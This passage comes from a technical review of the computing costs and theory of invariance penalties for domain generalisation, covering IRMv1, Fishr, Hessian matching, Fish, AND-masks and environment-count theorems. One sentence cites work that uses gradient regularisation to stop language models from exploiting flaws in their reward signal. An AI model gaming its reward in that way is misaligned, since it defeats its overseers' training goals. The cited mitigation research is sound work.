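On models of 57 to 306 million parameters, the switch and a related change to what the program saves cut this memory by around 75% or more in four out of five configurations. The median time saving was 12%. The memory saving grew with model size and levelled off at about 90% on GPUs, in tests of up to 16 billion parameters. From one billion parameters upwards, the standard version would have needed more than ten times the available memory, so the figures for those sizes presumably come from the compiler's memory plan, not from completed runs. The memory figures also leave out parameters and optimiser states, whose memory use the switch doesn't reduce.

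Less evidence is available for environment penalties at this scale. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had adapted IRM, V-REx or gradient matching to text generation with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves a language model's original weights fixed. LoRA gives the gradients far fewer entries, but the gradient for an added matrix in an early layer still depends on the backward pass through all the layers above it, so double backpropagation has to cover those layers too. Computing time therefore depends more on the depth of the earliest penalised parameter than on the number of parameters.

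Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalised the gradient with respect to all the weights of language models to stop the models from exploiting flaws in their reward signal. They avoided double backpropagation by approximating the Hessian-gradient product $Hg$ from the difference between two ordinary gradients at nearby parameter values.

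### Why IRMv1 is cheap

IRMv1 differentiates with respect to the scalar $w$ that multiplies the network's output. Let $u$ be the vector of logits for one example, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the label, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the logits scaled by $w$, the cross-entropy is $\log\sum_ke^{wu_k}-w\sum_ky_ku_k$. Its derivative at $w=1$ is

$$\sum_ku_k(p_k-y_k)=u\cdot(p-y).$$

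Let $c_e$ be the mean of this quantity over the $n$ examples from environment $e$. The IRMv1 penalty is $c_e^2$, a plain function of the logits, much like the loss itself. One ordinary backward pass therefore handles both. In ERM, that pass starts from $(p_j-y_j)/n$ for logit $j$ of each example. In IRMv1 it starts from

$$\frac1n\Big\{(p_j-y_j)+2\lambda c_e\Big[(p_j-y_j)+p_j\Big(u_j-\sum_kp_ku_k\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

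and then runs through the network exactly as before. If the program splits the batch in half to avoid bias, each half uses the value of $c_e$ from the other half. The extra work is a few hundred operations per image for 65 classes, compared with billions for the network.

The short example program by Arjovsky and colleagues uses PyTorch, the machine-learning library, to record a backward pass and differentiate it. But that backward pass runs only from the loss to $w$, through the loss function and one multiplication, so the recorded part is tiny and doesn't include the network's layers. The second derivatives it computes are mixed derivatives in $w$ and the logits, which the formula above already contains.

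Measured times fit this account. Hemati and colleagues timed 100 training steps of several methods on Colored MNIST:

| Method | Time relative to ERM | What the penalty differentiates |
|---|---|---|
| Fishr | 1.7 | the loss of each example |
| IRMv1 | 1.8 | the risk, by one scalar |
| CORAL | 2.1 | nothing |
| Group DRO | 2.1 | nothing |
| V-REx | 2.2 | nothing |
| Hessian-gradient products | 2.6 | the risk, twice |
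| Hutchinson's method | 4.1 | the risk, twice |

V-REx and group DRO took longer than IRMv1, even though they need no second derivatives. The times for IRMv1 varied by 17% between runs, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. Even so, most of IRMv1's overhead here can't come from second derivatives. It more likely comes from handling each environment separately, which all of these methods do.

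### Penalties on the head and on the whole network

Other penalties use the gradient with respect to the whole classifier head. For a linear head with features $z$, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is the mean of $(p_k-y_k)z$. All of these quantities are available after the forward pass, so these penalties also don't require double backpropagation through the network. They do require more storage than IRMv1, because the gradient has $Cd$ entries for $C$ classes and $d$ features, whereas IRMv1's has one.

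Fishr needs these numbers for every example separately. Ramé and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, the head has 14,343 parameters, and Fishr added 2.7% to ERM's training time and 0.2% to its memory. On DomainNet, with 345 classes, the head has 706,905 parameters. The gradients for a batch of 32 images then take 90 MB per environment, and Fishr added 6.5% to the time and 7.0% to the memory. Comparing full covariance matrices of the gradients would have been out of the question, since each would have 500 billion entries and take 2,000 GB. (The paper prints $5\times10^8$ entries, but the square of 706,905 is about $5\times10^{11}$.)

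Ramé and colleagues could not apply Fishr to all of ResNet-50 because the per-example gradients did not fit in memory. For 32 images, these gradients would take about 3 GB per environment, and the program would also need memory to record how it computed them. On Colored MNIST, where the network is small enough to apply Fishr to all of it, restricting Fishr to the head lowered test accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.5%.

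Penalties on Hessians add another round of differentiation. Hemati and colleagues point out that two rounds of backpropagation give the exact Hessian-gradient product, so evaluating the penalty takes two rounds. Training on it takes a third, which involves third derivatives. If the penalty covers only the head, the earlier rounds stay within the head and only the last runs through the network, whereas a penalty on all the weights would require every round to run through all the layers.

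| Penalty | Extra work in a training step |
|---|---|
| V-REx, group DRO | one weight per environment |
| IRMv1 | a formula in the logits |
| CORAL | a $d\times d$ covariance matrix per environment |
| IGA on the head | $Cd$ numbers per environment |
| Fishr on the head | $Cd$ numbers per example |
| Hessian matching on the head | up to $(Cd)^2$ numbers per environment |
| IGA or IDGM on all weights | one Hessian-vector product per environment |
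| Fishr on all weights | double backpropagation and a full gradient per example |
| Hessian matching on all weights | third derivatives through the whole network |

The upper rows are only roughly in order. For example, Hessian matching on a head with very many classes can need more memory than IGA on an entire small network.

### Matching Hessians without forming them

Chen and colleagues' method, closed-form moment alignment, computes the gradients and Hessians of the head from formulas. For one example, the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the head is

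$$H=A\otimes zz^\top,\qquad A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry $A_{kl}$ with the block $A_{kl}\,zz^\top$, giving a square matrix with $Cd$ rows. The fast version of the method builds these matrices and subtracts them from each other, which takes 2.5 GB of memory per environment for 65 classes.

The penalty only needs the squared distances between Hessians, though, and these depend only on inner products. Write $\langle H,H'\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Then

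$$\frac1m\sum_e\|H_e-\bar H\|_F^2=\frac1m\sum_e\langle H_e,H_e\rangle-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{e,f}\langle H_e,H_f\rangle.$$

Each $H_e$ is an average over examples, so $\langle H_e,H_f\rangle$ is an average over pairs of examples, one from each environment. For a pair $i$, $j$, the Kronecker structure gives

$$\langle H_i,H_j\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(A_iA_j)\,(z_i\cdot z_j)^2.$$

No matrix with $Cd$ rows appears any more. Setting $i=j$ gives the standard identity for the norm of a Kronecker product, $\|H\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2\,\|zz^\top\|_F^2$. Chen and colleagues mistakenly print the traces of $A$ and $zz^\top$ in place of their squared norms. With two classes at probability one half and $\|z\|^2=4$, $\|H\|_F^2$ is 4, but the printed equation gives 2. The derivation in their appendix uses the correct formula for pairs.

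Their low-memory version computes these traces for all pairs, and they describe it as slower than the fast one. It need not be. The trace of $A_iA_j$ works out to

$$\sum_kp_kq_k(1-p_k-q_k)+(p\cdot q)^2,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two examples' probabilities. A batch of 96 images has 4,656 distinct pairs, and a few million multiplications cover all of them. Filling in a single Hessian for 65 classes means computing 623 million entries. If the low-memory version is slower in practice, the likely reason is how the program carries out the calculation.

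### Measurements on image benchmarks

Chen and colleagues timed these methods on several benchmarks, including VLCS, which combines four photo collections with five classes, and OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects. They used a small vision transformer for the photographs.

| Method | Colored MNIST, seconds per step | VLCS, seconds per step | OfficeHome, seconds per step | VLCS, GB | OfficeHome, GB |
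|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| CORAL | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Hessian-gradient products | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Fishr | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Closed-form alignment, fast | 0.07 | 0.74 | did not run | 14.0 | over 75 |
| Closed-form alignment, low memory | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Hutchinson's method | 4.17 | 7.76 | 7.84 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

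The difference in memory is clearest on OfficeHome, where the fast version of closed-form alignment did not fit on a single GPU and the low-memory version needed under 14 GB. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of camera-trap photographs with ten classes, the fast version used 3.1 GB more than the low-memory version. That is about fifty times the size of one head Hessian, so the fast version evidently holds many matrices of that size at once.

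Many of the other differences come more from how the methods were programmed than from the methods themselves. Two of the penalised methods that use second derivatives took less memory than ERM, though adding a penalty can't reduce memory use. Fishr and both versions of closed-form alignment took about twice as much memory as ERM on VLCS. The Hessian of a head with five classes and 384 features takes only 15 MB, so it can't account for the extra 7 GB, but storing the whole network's activations twice could.

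Fishr's overhead on PACS also differs widely between papers. Ramé and colleagues measured 2.7% more training time than ERM, while Chen and colleagues measured 87% more, with a smaller head. Chen and colleagues warn that their times depend on the state of the hardware during training, so users should time Fishr on their own set-up before relying on either figure.

Hutchinson's method is the slowest in every column, taking 19 times as long as ERM on VLCS and 150 times as long on Colored MNIST. If Chen and colleagues used 100 random vectors per environment, as Hemati and colleagues did, a step on VLCS, with three training environments, takes 300 products, and each adds about 25 milliseconds. On Colored MNIST, with two training environments, each product adds 21 milliseconds, even though the network and the images are far smaller. The delay therefore seems to come from running hundreds of small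 operations one after another, so it grows with the number of environments and vectors rather than the size of the model.

For a linear head, this sampling is unnecessary. The diagonal entry of the head's Hessian for class $k$ and feature $j$ is the mean of $p_k(1-p_k)z_j^2$, which takes one line of code to compute. Sampling makes sense only for parameters deeper in the network, where no such formula exists.

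### Batches, noise and tuning

Time per step does not capture several other computational requirements. Any comparison between environments needs data from more than one of them at each step. In Chen and colleagues' runs, every method, including ERM, received 32 photographs per environment, so the table does not show how much time or memory this requirement adds. It is easy to meet with three environments, but with the 243 cameras that Eastwood and colleagues used to test quantile risk minimisation, 32 photographs from each would make a batch of 7,776. Sampling a few cameras at each step would keep the batch smaller but make the penalty noisier, because it would depend on which cameras were drawn.

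A penalty that compares every pair of 243 environments needs 29,403 comparisons. Hemati and colleagues instead compare each environment with the average, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of environments. Penalties on all the weights also need a separate gradient for each environment, whereas ERM can add the gradients up as it goes. In a model with a billion parameters, each gradient takes 4 GB.

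Noise in the estimates has to be paid for with larger batches, more samples or a longer memory. Fishr uses a running average of each environment's gradient variances:

$$\bar v_e^{\,t}=\gamma\,\bar v_e^{\,t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,v_e^{\,t}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 steps. The program treats the old values as constants, so it stores only one extra number per head parameter per environment, about 14 MB for five DomainNet environments. The drawback is that the old variances were computed with earlier versions of the network.

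Hutchinson's method can give poor estimates of the Hessian's diagonal even with 100 random vectors. The typical error in one diagonal entry is then a tenth of the square root of the sum of the squares of the other entries in its row. In a head with 1,920 weights, if those other entries are each a tenth of the diagonal entry, the error is 44% of the diagonal entry. Hemati and colleagues rely on the Hessian being nearly diagonal after training, which would make the error much smaller. Closed-form alignment avoids this sampling error but has the usual bias from squaring minibatch averages. Leaving out the pairs in which an image is paired with itself would remove that bias without adding computation.

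Tuning can easily take more compute than the second derivatives. Closed-form alignment has two penalty weights and a warm-up length to tune, none of which ERM has. Chen and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, which makes 49 combinations, and then repeated the five best settings with four more random seeds. These experiments, including the runs for the other methods, took five days on four GPUs, although the models were only linear classifiers on 100 features.

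The experiments on full networks compared four methods on five benchmarks, holding out each environment in turn. Testing five random settings per method, with three runs of each, took 1,260 training runs and about ten days on four GPUs. The benchmark guidelines recommend 20 settings, which would have taken 5,040 runs and about 40 days. The paper acknowledges that the smaller search may have kept the methods from performing as well as they could.

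A user can't safely copy a penalty weight from another dataset. In the linear experiments, the best weight for Fishr was 100 on Waterbirds, 10 on celebrity photographs and 10,000 on a text task. For closed-form alignment, the best weights on the Hessian penalty for the same three datasets were 1,000, 100 and 1, and the best warm-up lengths were 2,100, 4,000 and 0 steps.

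## First-order methods that avoid second derivatives

Training directly on the IDGM objective, which rewards the inner product of different environments' gradients, requires double backpropagation through every layer it covers. First-order methods are meant to produce a similar effect using ordinary gradients. One way is to compute a gradient at slightly displaced weights, because the change in the gradient between two nearby points depends on the curvature there. Fish, which Shi and colleagues designed to approximate IDGM, does this by training on one environment after another.

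### How Fish works

One iteration of Fish looks like this:

```
copy = theta
for each environment e, in random order
    g = gradient of the risk on a minibatch from e, taken at copy
    copy = copy - alpha * g
theta = theta + epsilon * (copy - theta)
```

The first line copies the weights. The loop takes one ordinary training step per environment, each starting where the previous one ended. The last line moves the original weights a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the copy. With $\epsilon=1$, Fish would be ordinary training on minibatches that each come from a single environment.

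Nothing in this procedure mentions an inner product. It comes from the fact that the second gradient is taken after the first step. Take two environments with gradients $g_1,g_2$ and Hessians $H_1,H_2$ at the starting weights $\theta$. If environment 1 comes first, the second gradient is

$$\nabla R_2(\theta-\alpha g_1)\approx g_2-\alpha H_2g_1,$$

and the copy ends at $\theta-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\alpha^2H_2g_1$. In the other order, the last term is $\alpha^2H_1g_2$. Both orders are equally likely, so on average the copy ends at

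$$\theta-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}(H_2g_1+H_1g_2)=\theta-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2),$$

apart from terms in $\alpha^3$ and higher. The last step is the product rule. Fish therefore takes the ordinary training step plus a small step that increases the inner product. (The paper prints this term with the wrong sign in its two-environment formula, but its general formula has the right one.)

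A one-parameter example confirms the formula. Let $R_1=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $R_2=(\theta-2)^2$, with $\theta=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The gradients at the start are −1 and −4.

| Procedure | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1, then 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Environment 2, then 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| One step along the summed gradient | – | 0.50 |

The average over the two orders is 0.47, which is 0.03 less than the summed gradient gives. The inner product is $2(\theta-1)(\theta-2)$ and its slope at 0 is −6, so the formula predicts a difference of $0.005\times(-6)=-0.03$. The prediction is exact because both risks are quadratic.

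The inner product is 1.50 at 0.50 and 1.62 at 0.47, so Fish has raised it. But the two gradients point the same way at both places. The product is larger at 0.47 only because both gradients are longer there, since Fish has moved less far towards the minimum. Direct optimisation avoids this by dividing the product by the lengths of the gradients, which Fish does not do.

### The origin in Reptile

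Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, had already worked out this expansion for Reptile, a meta-learning method that looks for initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. Reptile picks one task, takes $k$ training steps on it and moves the initial weights part of the way to the result. With $k=1$ this is ordinary training on the average loss. With two or more steps, the inner product appears, but it is between gradients from different minibatches of the same task. Fish takes its steps on different environments, so it rewards agreement between their gradients.

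Reptile was itself a substitute for MAML, a meta-learning method that needs second derivatives because it differentiates through the training steps. Reptile takes less compute, but it weakens the effect. With two steps, the inner-product term, relative to the ordinary gradient, is a quarter as large in Reptile as in MAML.

Takagi, Nagano and colleagues, in *Analysis of Trainability of Gradient-based Multi-environment Learning from Gradient Norm Regularization Perspective*, point out that rewarding the inner product also rewards large gradients. Their simulations confirm that MAML keeps gradients larger during training. This may be useful in meta-learning, because large gradients can help a model adapt quickly to a new task. Large gradients are harder to justify in a model that must work in a new environment without further training.

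### The penalty weight hidden in the step size

Fish gives the user no penalty weight to set, but it does use one implicitly. With $m$ environments, every pair contributes a term like the one above, and the average movement of the copy is

$$-\alpha m\,\nabla\Big[\frac1m\sum_eR_e-\frac{\alpha(m-1)}{4}\,\widehat G\Big],$$

where $\widehat G$ is the average inner product over pairs of environments. This is a step on the IDGM objective with penalty weight $\gamma=\alpha(m-1)/4$. In their experiment on tissue images from three hospitals, Shi and colleagues used plain gradient descent with $\alpha=0.001$, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.0005.

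A weight this small may have very little effect. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, pooled ERM puts a weight of 0.9375 on the spurious feature $X_2$, and Fish with $\alpha=0.01$ settles at 0.939.

Fish also cannot leave a minimum that all the environments share, because every gradient is zero there. Direct optimisation can, if $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(2h)$, where $h$ is the curvature. For Fish with two environments, the same condition would require $h$ to exceed $2/\alpha$, and at that curvature ordinary gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ already diverges. Shi and colleagues nevertheless report the same weights for Fish as for direct optimisation on their four-feature dataset, where ERM's rule is the best possible in both training environments. With small steps and enough time, Fish should have ended up with ERM's rule, so the result probably depends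 on the step size or on when training stopped.

Shi and colleagues prove that Fish approximates IDGM, but only in a limited sense. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the direction of the Fish update minus the ordinary ERM step approaches that of the gradient of $\widehat G$, but this remainder also becomes negligible next to the ERM step. A larger $\alpha$ gives the remainder more influence, but the approximation then no longer holds. Nichol and colleagues give the same warning for Reptile, whose expansion holds only if the step size times the number of steps is small.

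A variant called SmoothFish restores some control over the strength of the effect. It also computes each environment's gradient at the original weights, and it multiplies the difference between the Fish step and the ERM step by a chosen factor. This nearly doubles the number of gradients computed. Shi and colleagues tried factors from 0, which is ERM, to 1, which is Fish, and report that the choice made little difference. They did not try factors above 1, which would have strengthened the effect.

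### The test on coloured shapes

Even a weak influence on training can determine which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. Shi and colleagues built such a dataset, CdSprites, in which a network must tell squares from ovals. Each training environment has two colours of its own, one for squares and one for ovals. With $N$ environments, a network can classify every training image correctly either by shape or by memorising $2N$ colours. The test images have random colours.

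All methods reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy for both Fish and direct optimisation of IDGM exceeded 90% from ten environments onwards and came close to 100% from twenty. ERM stayed near chance up to twenty environments and reached 95% only at forty or more. With fifteen environments, Shi and colleagues also tracked the normalised inner product of the gradients, which ignores their lengths. It rose under Fish and stayed level under ERM, so the gradients' directions became more similar under Fish here.

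Two variations indicate that accuracy depends on how the data is grouped. When Shi and colleagues filled Fish's minibatches at random instead of by environment, test accuracy with ten environments fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Reptile, which takes all the steps of an iteration on one environment, stayed at 50% however many environments there were. Grouping mattered much less on photographs, where random minibatches lowered accuracy by about two points on two benchmarks and did not lower it on a third.

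Fish ran about ten times faster than direct optimisation. Fish computes no more gradients than ERM, and the double backpropagation in the direct method should take only about three times the arithmetic of ERM, so part of the tenfold difference probably comes from how the direct method was implemented.

A count of gradients doesn't capture all the time and memory that Fish needs. Each step of Fish has to wait for the one before, whereas ERM can process examples from all environments in parallel as one large batch. Fish also needs memory for a second copy of the weights. With hundreds or thousands of environments, a full pass would take too long, so Shi and colleagues drew five or ten environments at random for each iteration.

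On most of the larger datasets, they also started from a network already trained with ERM, and the length of that warm-up could greatly affect accuracy. Accuracy on the hospital images fell from 79% after a short warm-up to 64% after ERM had converged, while accuracy on satellite images rose from 22% to 33%.

### Finite differences

The products $H_2g_1$ and $H_1g_2$ appear in Fish only in combination with ordinary training steps. A program can also estimate such a product separately, from two gradients of the same risk:

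$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla R(\theta+\eta v)-\nabla R(\theta)}{\eta}.$$

This follows from the same expansion as before, $\nabla R(\theta+\eta v)\approx\nabla R(\theta)+\eta Hv$. The distance $\eta$ is independent of the training step, so the user can choose any penalty weight and normalise the inner product. Ackermann and colleagues used this approach to penalise gradients in language models.

IGA penalises the variance of the gradients, which requires the product $H_e(g_e-\bar g)$ for each environment. The program computes every environment's gradient at $\theta$, then again at $\theta+\eta(g_e-\bar g)$. This takes about twice the arithmetic of ERM, compared with three times for double backpropagation. The program doesn't have to record the backward pass, but it must store the separate gradients.

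The finite-difference estimate is less accurate than the exact second derivative, and its error is sensitive to the step size $\eta$. Suppose $R=e^\theta$ and $\theta=0$, where the second derivative is exactly 1. With $\eta=0.1$ the estimate is 1.05, and with $\eta=0.001$ it is 1.0005. But if the program keeps only three significant digits, the gradient at 0.001 rounds from 1.001 to 1.00 and the estimate becomes 0. Large models are often trained in number formats with about this precision, so a small $\eta$ can make the estimate fail completely, while a large one makes it less accurate. Using gradients at $\theta+\eta v$ and $\theta-\eta v$ reduces the error from a large $\eta$ but requires computing another gradient.

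Both gradients must also come from the same minibatch. Otherwise, the random difference between minibatches is also divided by $\eta$, which multiplies the noise by a hundred when $\eta=0.01$. Fish uses a different minibatch for each step, but it never divides by a small number. Its inner-product term is small relative to the noise in each iteration and becomes noticeable only over many iterations.

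### Sign-agreement masks

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, changed how training combines the gradients and left the objective alone. Their AND-mask compares the signs of the environments' gradients for each parameter. If enough of them agree, the parameter takes the usual averaged step, and otherwise it does not move. With $d$ environments and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the rule for parameter $j$ is to move only if

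$$\Big|\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|\ge\tau d.$$

The method is ordinary training at $\tau=0$ and requires all signs to agree at $\tau=1$. With ten environments and $\tau=0.8$, at least nine signs must agree.

The AND-mask approximates a geometric mean of the gradients across environments. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that an ordinary average is too permissive because one environment with a large gradient can make it large, while the geometric mean is large only if every gradient is. For example, gradients of 1 and 4 have an average of 2.5 and a geometric mean of 2, while gradients of 0.01 and 4 have an average of about 2 but a geometric mean of only 0.2. The AND-mask uses the average in both cases, so it doesn't preserve the tenfold difference between the geometric means. Parascandolo and colleagues accepted this because adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's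 steps anyway.

In principle the mask needs no more computation than ordinary gradient descent, but current software adds up the gradients within a minibatch before their signs can be compared. In one experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate an expert player of a computer game using one game level at a time, and let through only the gradients that stayed consistent from level to level.

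The filter is strong only if there are many environments. If the signs are random, all $d$ of them agree with probability $2^{1-d}$, which is 0.2% for ten environments but 25% for three and 50% for two. Parascandolo and colleagues' most striking results use many environments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after shuffling all the labels, and treated each of the 80 images in a minibatch as a separate environment. With ordinary training, the network memorised the random labels. Raising the threshold slightly prevented this, but the network still learned normally when given the correct labels.

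Parascandolo and colleagues also built a task in which the true rule is a pair of interlocking spirals and each environment has its own easy shortcut. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. IRM and several standard regularisers failed. Even so, they think the mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

Agreement in sign is a weak condition, as the three-variable example shows. At the invariant predictor, which uses only $X_1$, the slopes for the weight on $X_2$ are −20 and −40. The signs agree, so the mask allows the weight on $X_2$, the spurious feature, to grow. Training stops when this weight reaches about 0.91, where the slope in the first environment changes sign, and this is hardly better than ERM's 0.94.

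The mask can also stop training too early, at points where the gradient signs disagree and no parameter may move. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes these dead zones and proposes a softer rule that also depends on how much the gradients differ in size. Parameters with similar gradients across environments take nearly the full step and others take a smaller one, which allows a lower threshold for sign agreement. In the three-variable example, slopes of −20 and −40 would lead to a smaller step, but still in the wrong direction.

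### Alignment methods since 2025

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises Fish's sequential steps. It reports that, on Colored MNIST and PACS, the angle between Fish's update and each environment's gradient fluctuated considerably during training. The paper's method, POGM, starts a separate copy of the network for each environment from the same weights and trains each copy for a few steps (five in the standard setting). It then looks for a combined update that stays close to the average of the copies' weight changes and whose smallest inner product with any single copy's change is large.

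POGM needs no second derivatives because it treats the copies' movements as fixed vectors and only chooses one weight per environment. It therefore looks for a good compromise between the gradients as they are, whereas IDGM looks for parameters at which the gradients agree. POGM's weights are all positive, so wherever every environment's gradient points towards using the spurious feature, the compromise does too. At the invariant predictor in the three-variable example, POGM would immediately start using $X_2$.

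Do and colleagues acknowledge that the single weight per environment can change the length of a movement but not its direction, and that their program may run out of memory on very large models. Their method's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 66.3% when they chose the model using data from the test environment, but about 51% in the runs where they chose it using data from the training environments.

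The term "gradient matching" also refers to methods that don't compare environments. Anjum, Stockman and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms*, match the gradient of a loss to the gradient of the same loss at slightly shifted weights. The shift raises the loss, so matching the two gradients favours flat minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss only slightly. Like a finite difference, this requires only ordinary gradients. But a rule based on a spurious feature can also lie at a very flat minimum, and the method can't detect such a rule because it never compares environments.

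*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that most work in this area overlooks how unevenly training updates the parameters. Some parameters converge sooner than others, and some contribute more to accuracy on new data. Sign masks arguably make this worse, since they hold some parameters fixed while the rest are updated.

Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, use trial and error instead of second derivatives to align the environments' gradients. After a short warm-up, their method adds small random changes to all the weights and recomputes each environment's gradient. It keeps a change if the largest angle between any two environments' gradients shrinks and the loss rises by less than 0.1. The comparison ignores the gradients' lengths. Training then continues as ordinary ERM. On the VLCS photographs,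 gradient alignment rose sharply during the search and stayed higher afterwards.

With three training environments and 5,000 training steps, the search computes 75,000 gradients, compared with 15,000 for the whole of ordinary training. Ballas and Diou point out that the search takes up only 2% of the training steps, or 100 out of 5,000 on most of their benchmarks. But each of those steps tries 250 random changes, and every trial needs a gradient for each environment.

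Random changes to the weights are also a poor way to find the direction that would improve agreement fastest in a large network. Their network had about 25 million weights, so a random change would typically have only about one five-thousandth of its length along that direction. Finite differences would estimate the direction from two gradients per environment.

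## How many environments are needed, and where they come from

Invariant risk minimisation and related methods need data from several environments, which can be harder to get than computing time. A study may have access to three hospitals but not thirty. The environments must also differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so a rule that is optimal in one half is optimal in the other, even if it relies on a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can do harm. If one environment holds all the cows and the other all the camels, the best prediction in each is a constant, and not even the animal's shape is invariant.

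### General position and the linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove how many environments are enough in the linear case. In their setting, $Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the causes $Z_1$. Other variables, $Z_2$, may be correlated with both $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$. The learner observes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ only through $d$ inputs $X$, which are linear mixtures of the two from which $Z_1$ can be recovered. Let $v^*$ be the weights on $X$ that reproduce $\gamma\cdot Z_1$.

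Now take a representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs, and let $v$ be the weights of the whole predictor. A head is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when $\Phi$ maps the gradient $\nabla R_e(v)$ to zero. With squared error,

$$\tfrac12\nabla R_e(v)=\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}](v-v^*)-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e].$$

For an invariant predictor, the gradients from all the environments must therefore lie in the space of directions that $\Phi$ discards, which has $d-r$ dimensions. The environments are in linear general position if, at every wrong predictor $v\ne v^*$, their gradients span more than $d-r$ dimensions. No wrong predictor can then be invariant across the training environments.

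A count of equations shows how many environments this takes. For $m$ gradients in $d$ dimensions to fit into $d-r$ dimensions, they must satisfy $r(m-d+r)$ equations, and a wrong predictor has only $d$ weights to adjust. Unless the environments are related in some special way, there is no solution once the equations outnumber the weights, which happens when

$$m>d-r+\frac dr.$$

With ten inputs, this means 20 environments for a representation of rank 1, 14 for rank 2 and 8 for rank 5. The number grows with the number of inputs because a predictor can be wrong in more directions. It falls as the rank rises because the representation discards fewer directions in which disagreements could go undetected. For a rank 1 representation of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, the number is 1,568.

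Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and say two environments are often enough. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the formula gives four environments for a single feature, but two rule out every predictor except the causal one and the zero predictor. One reason is that the general position condition excludes gradients that line up at any wrong predictor, even though a predictor is invariant only if its gradients are also orthogonal to its own weights. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

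### More environments than spurious features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that the theorem does not connect the rank of $\Phi$ to the objective IRM minimises. They derive a simpler threshold for the number of environments needed in classification and prove that IRM fails below it.

In their model, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and the same variance in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. Except in degenerate cases, the solution to the IRM problem is the best invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments exceeds $d_s$.

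The proof of failure constructs a combination of spurious features that looks invariant. For a single Gaussian feature with means $\pm a$ and variance $s^2$, the best weight for predicting the log-odds of the label is $2a/s^2$. A combination $p\cdot Z_s$ of the spurious features, with $p$ of length 1, has means $\pm p\cdot\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. One head is optimal for it everywhere if

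$$\frac{p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=k\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per spurious feature. A solution exists if there are no more environments than spurious features and the environments' means are linearly independent.

Both outcomes occur in small cases. Suppose every variance is 1 and there is one invariant feature, with means $\pm1$. When the two labels are equally common, this feature alone gives 84% accuracy.

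| Spurious features | Means for $y=1$ in the training environments | Does a spurious combination look invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | no, the best weights are 2 and 4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | yes, the sum of the two features |
| 2 | (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) | no |
| 2 | (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) | yes, the same sum |

In the second row, the sum alone gives 98% accuracy in both training environments, so a predictor that ignores the invariant feature has a lower training risk than one that relies on it. IRM's best solution uses both the sum and the invariant feature and gets 99%, but its accuracy is 7% in a new environment where the spurious means change sign. The last row has the required number of environments, but the third is halfway between the other two, so it adds no constraint.

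Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images and other complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than there are available environments. Colored MNIST has two environments and only one spurious feature, so it passes the threshold. The researchers find no comparable threshold for non-linear mixtures.

Far fewer environments can be enough if they differ in a structured way. Suppose the spurious means stay the same and only the variance $\sigma_e^2$ changes. Then $p\cdot\mu$ is fixed while $\sigma_e^2$ varies, so no informative combination passes, and two environments are enough for any number of spurious features. This may explain why three environments sufficed in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments with twenty variables, where only the noise levels differed.

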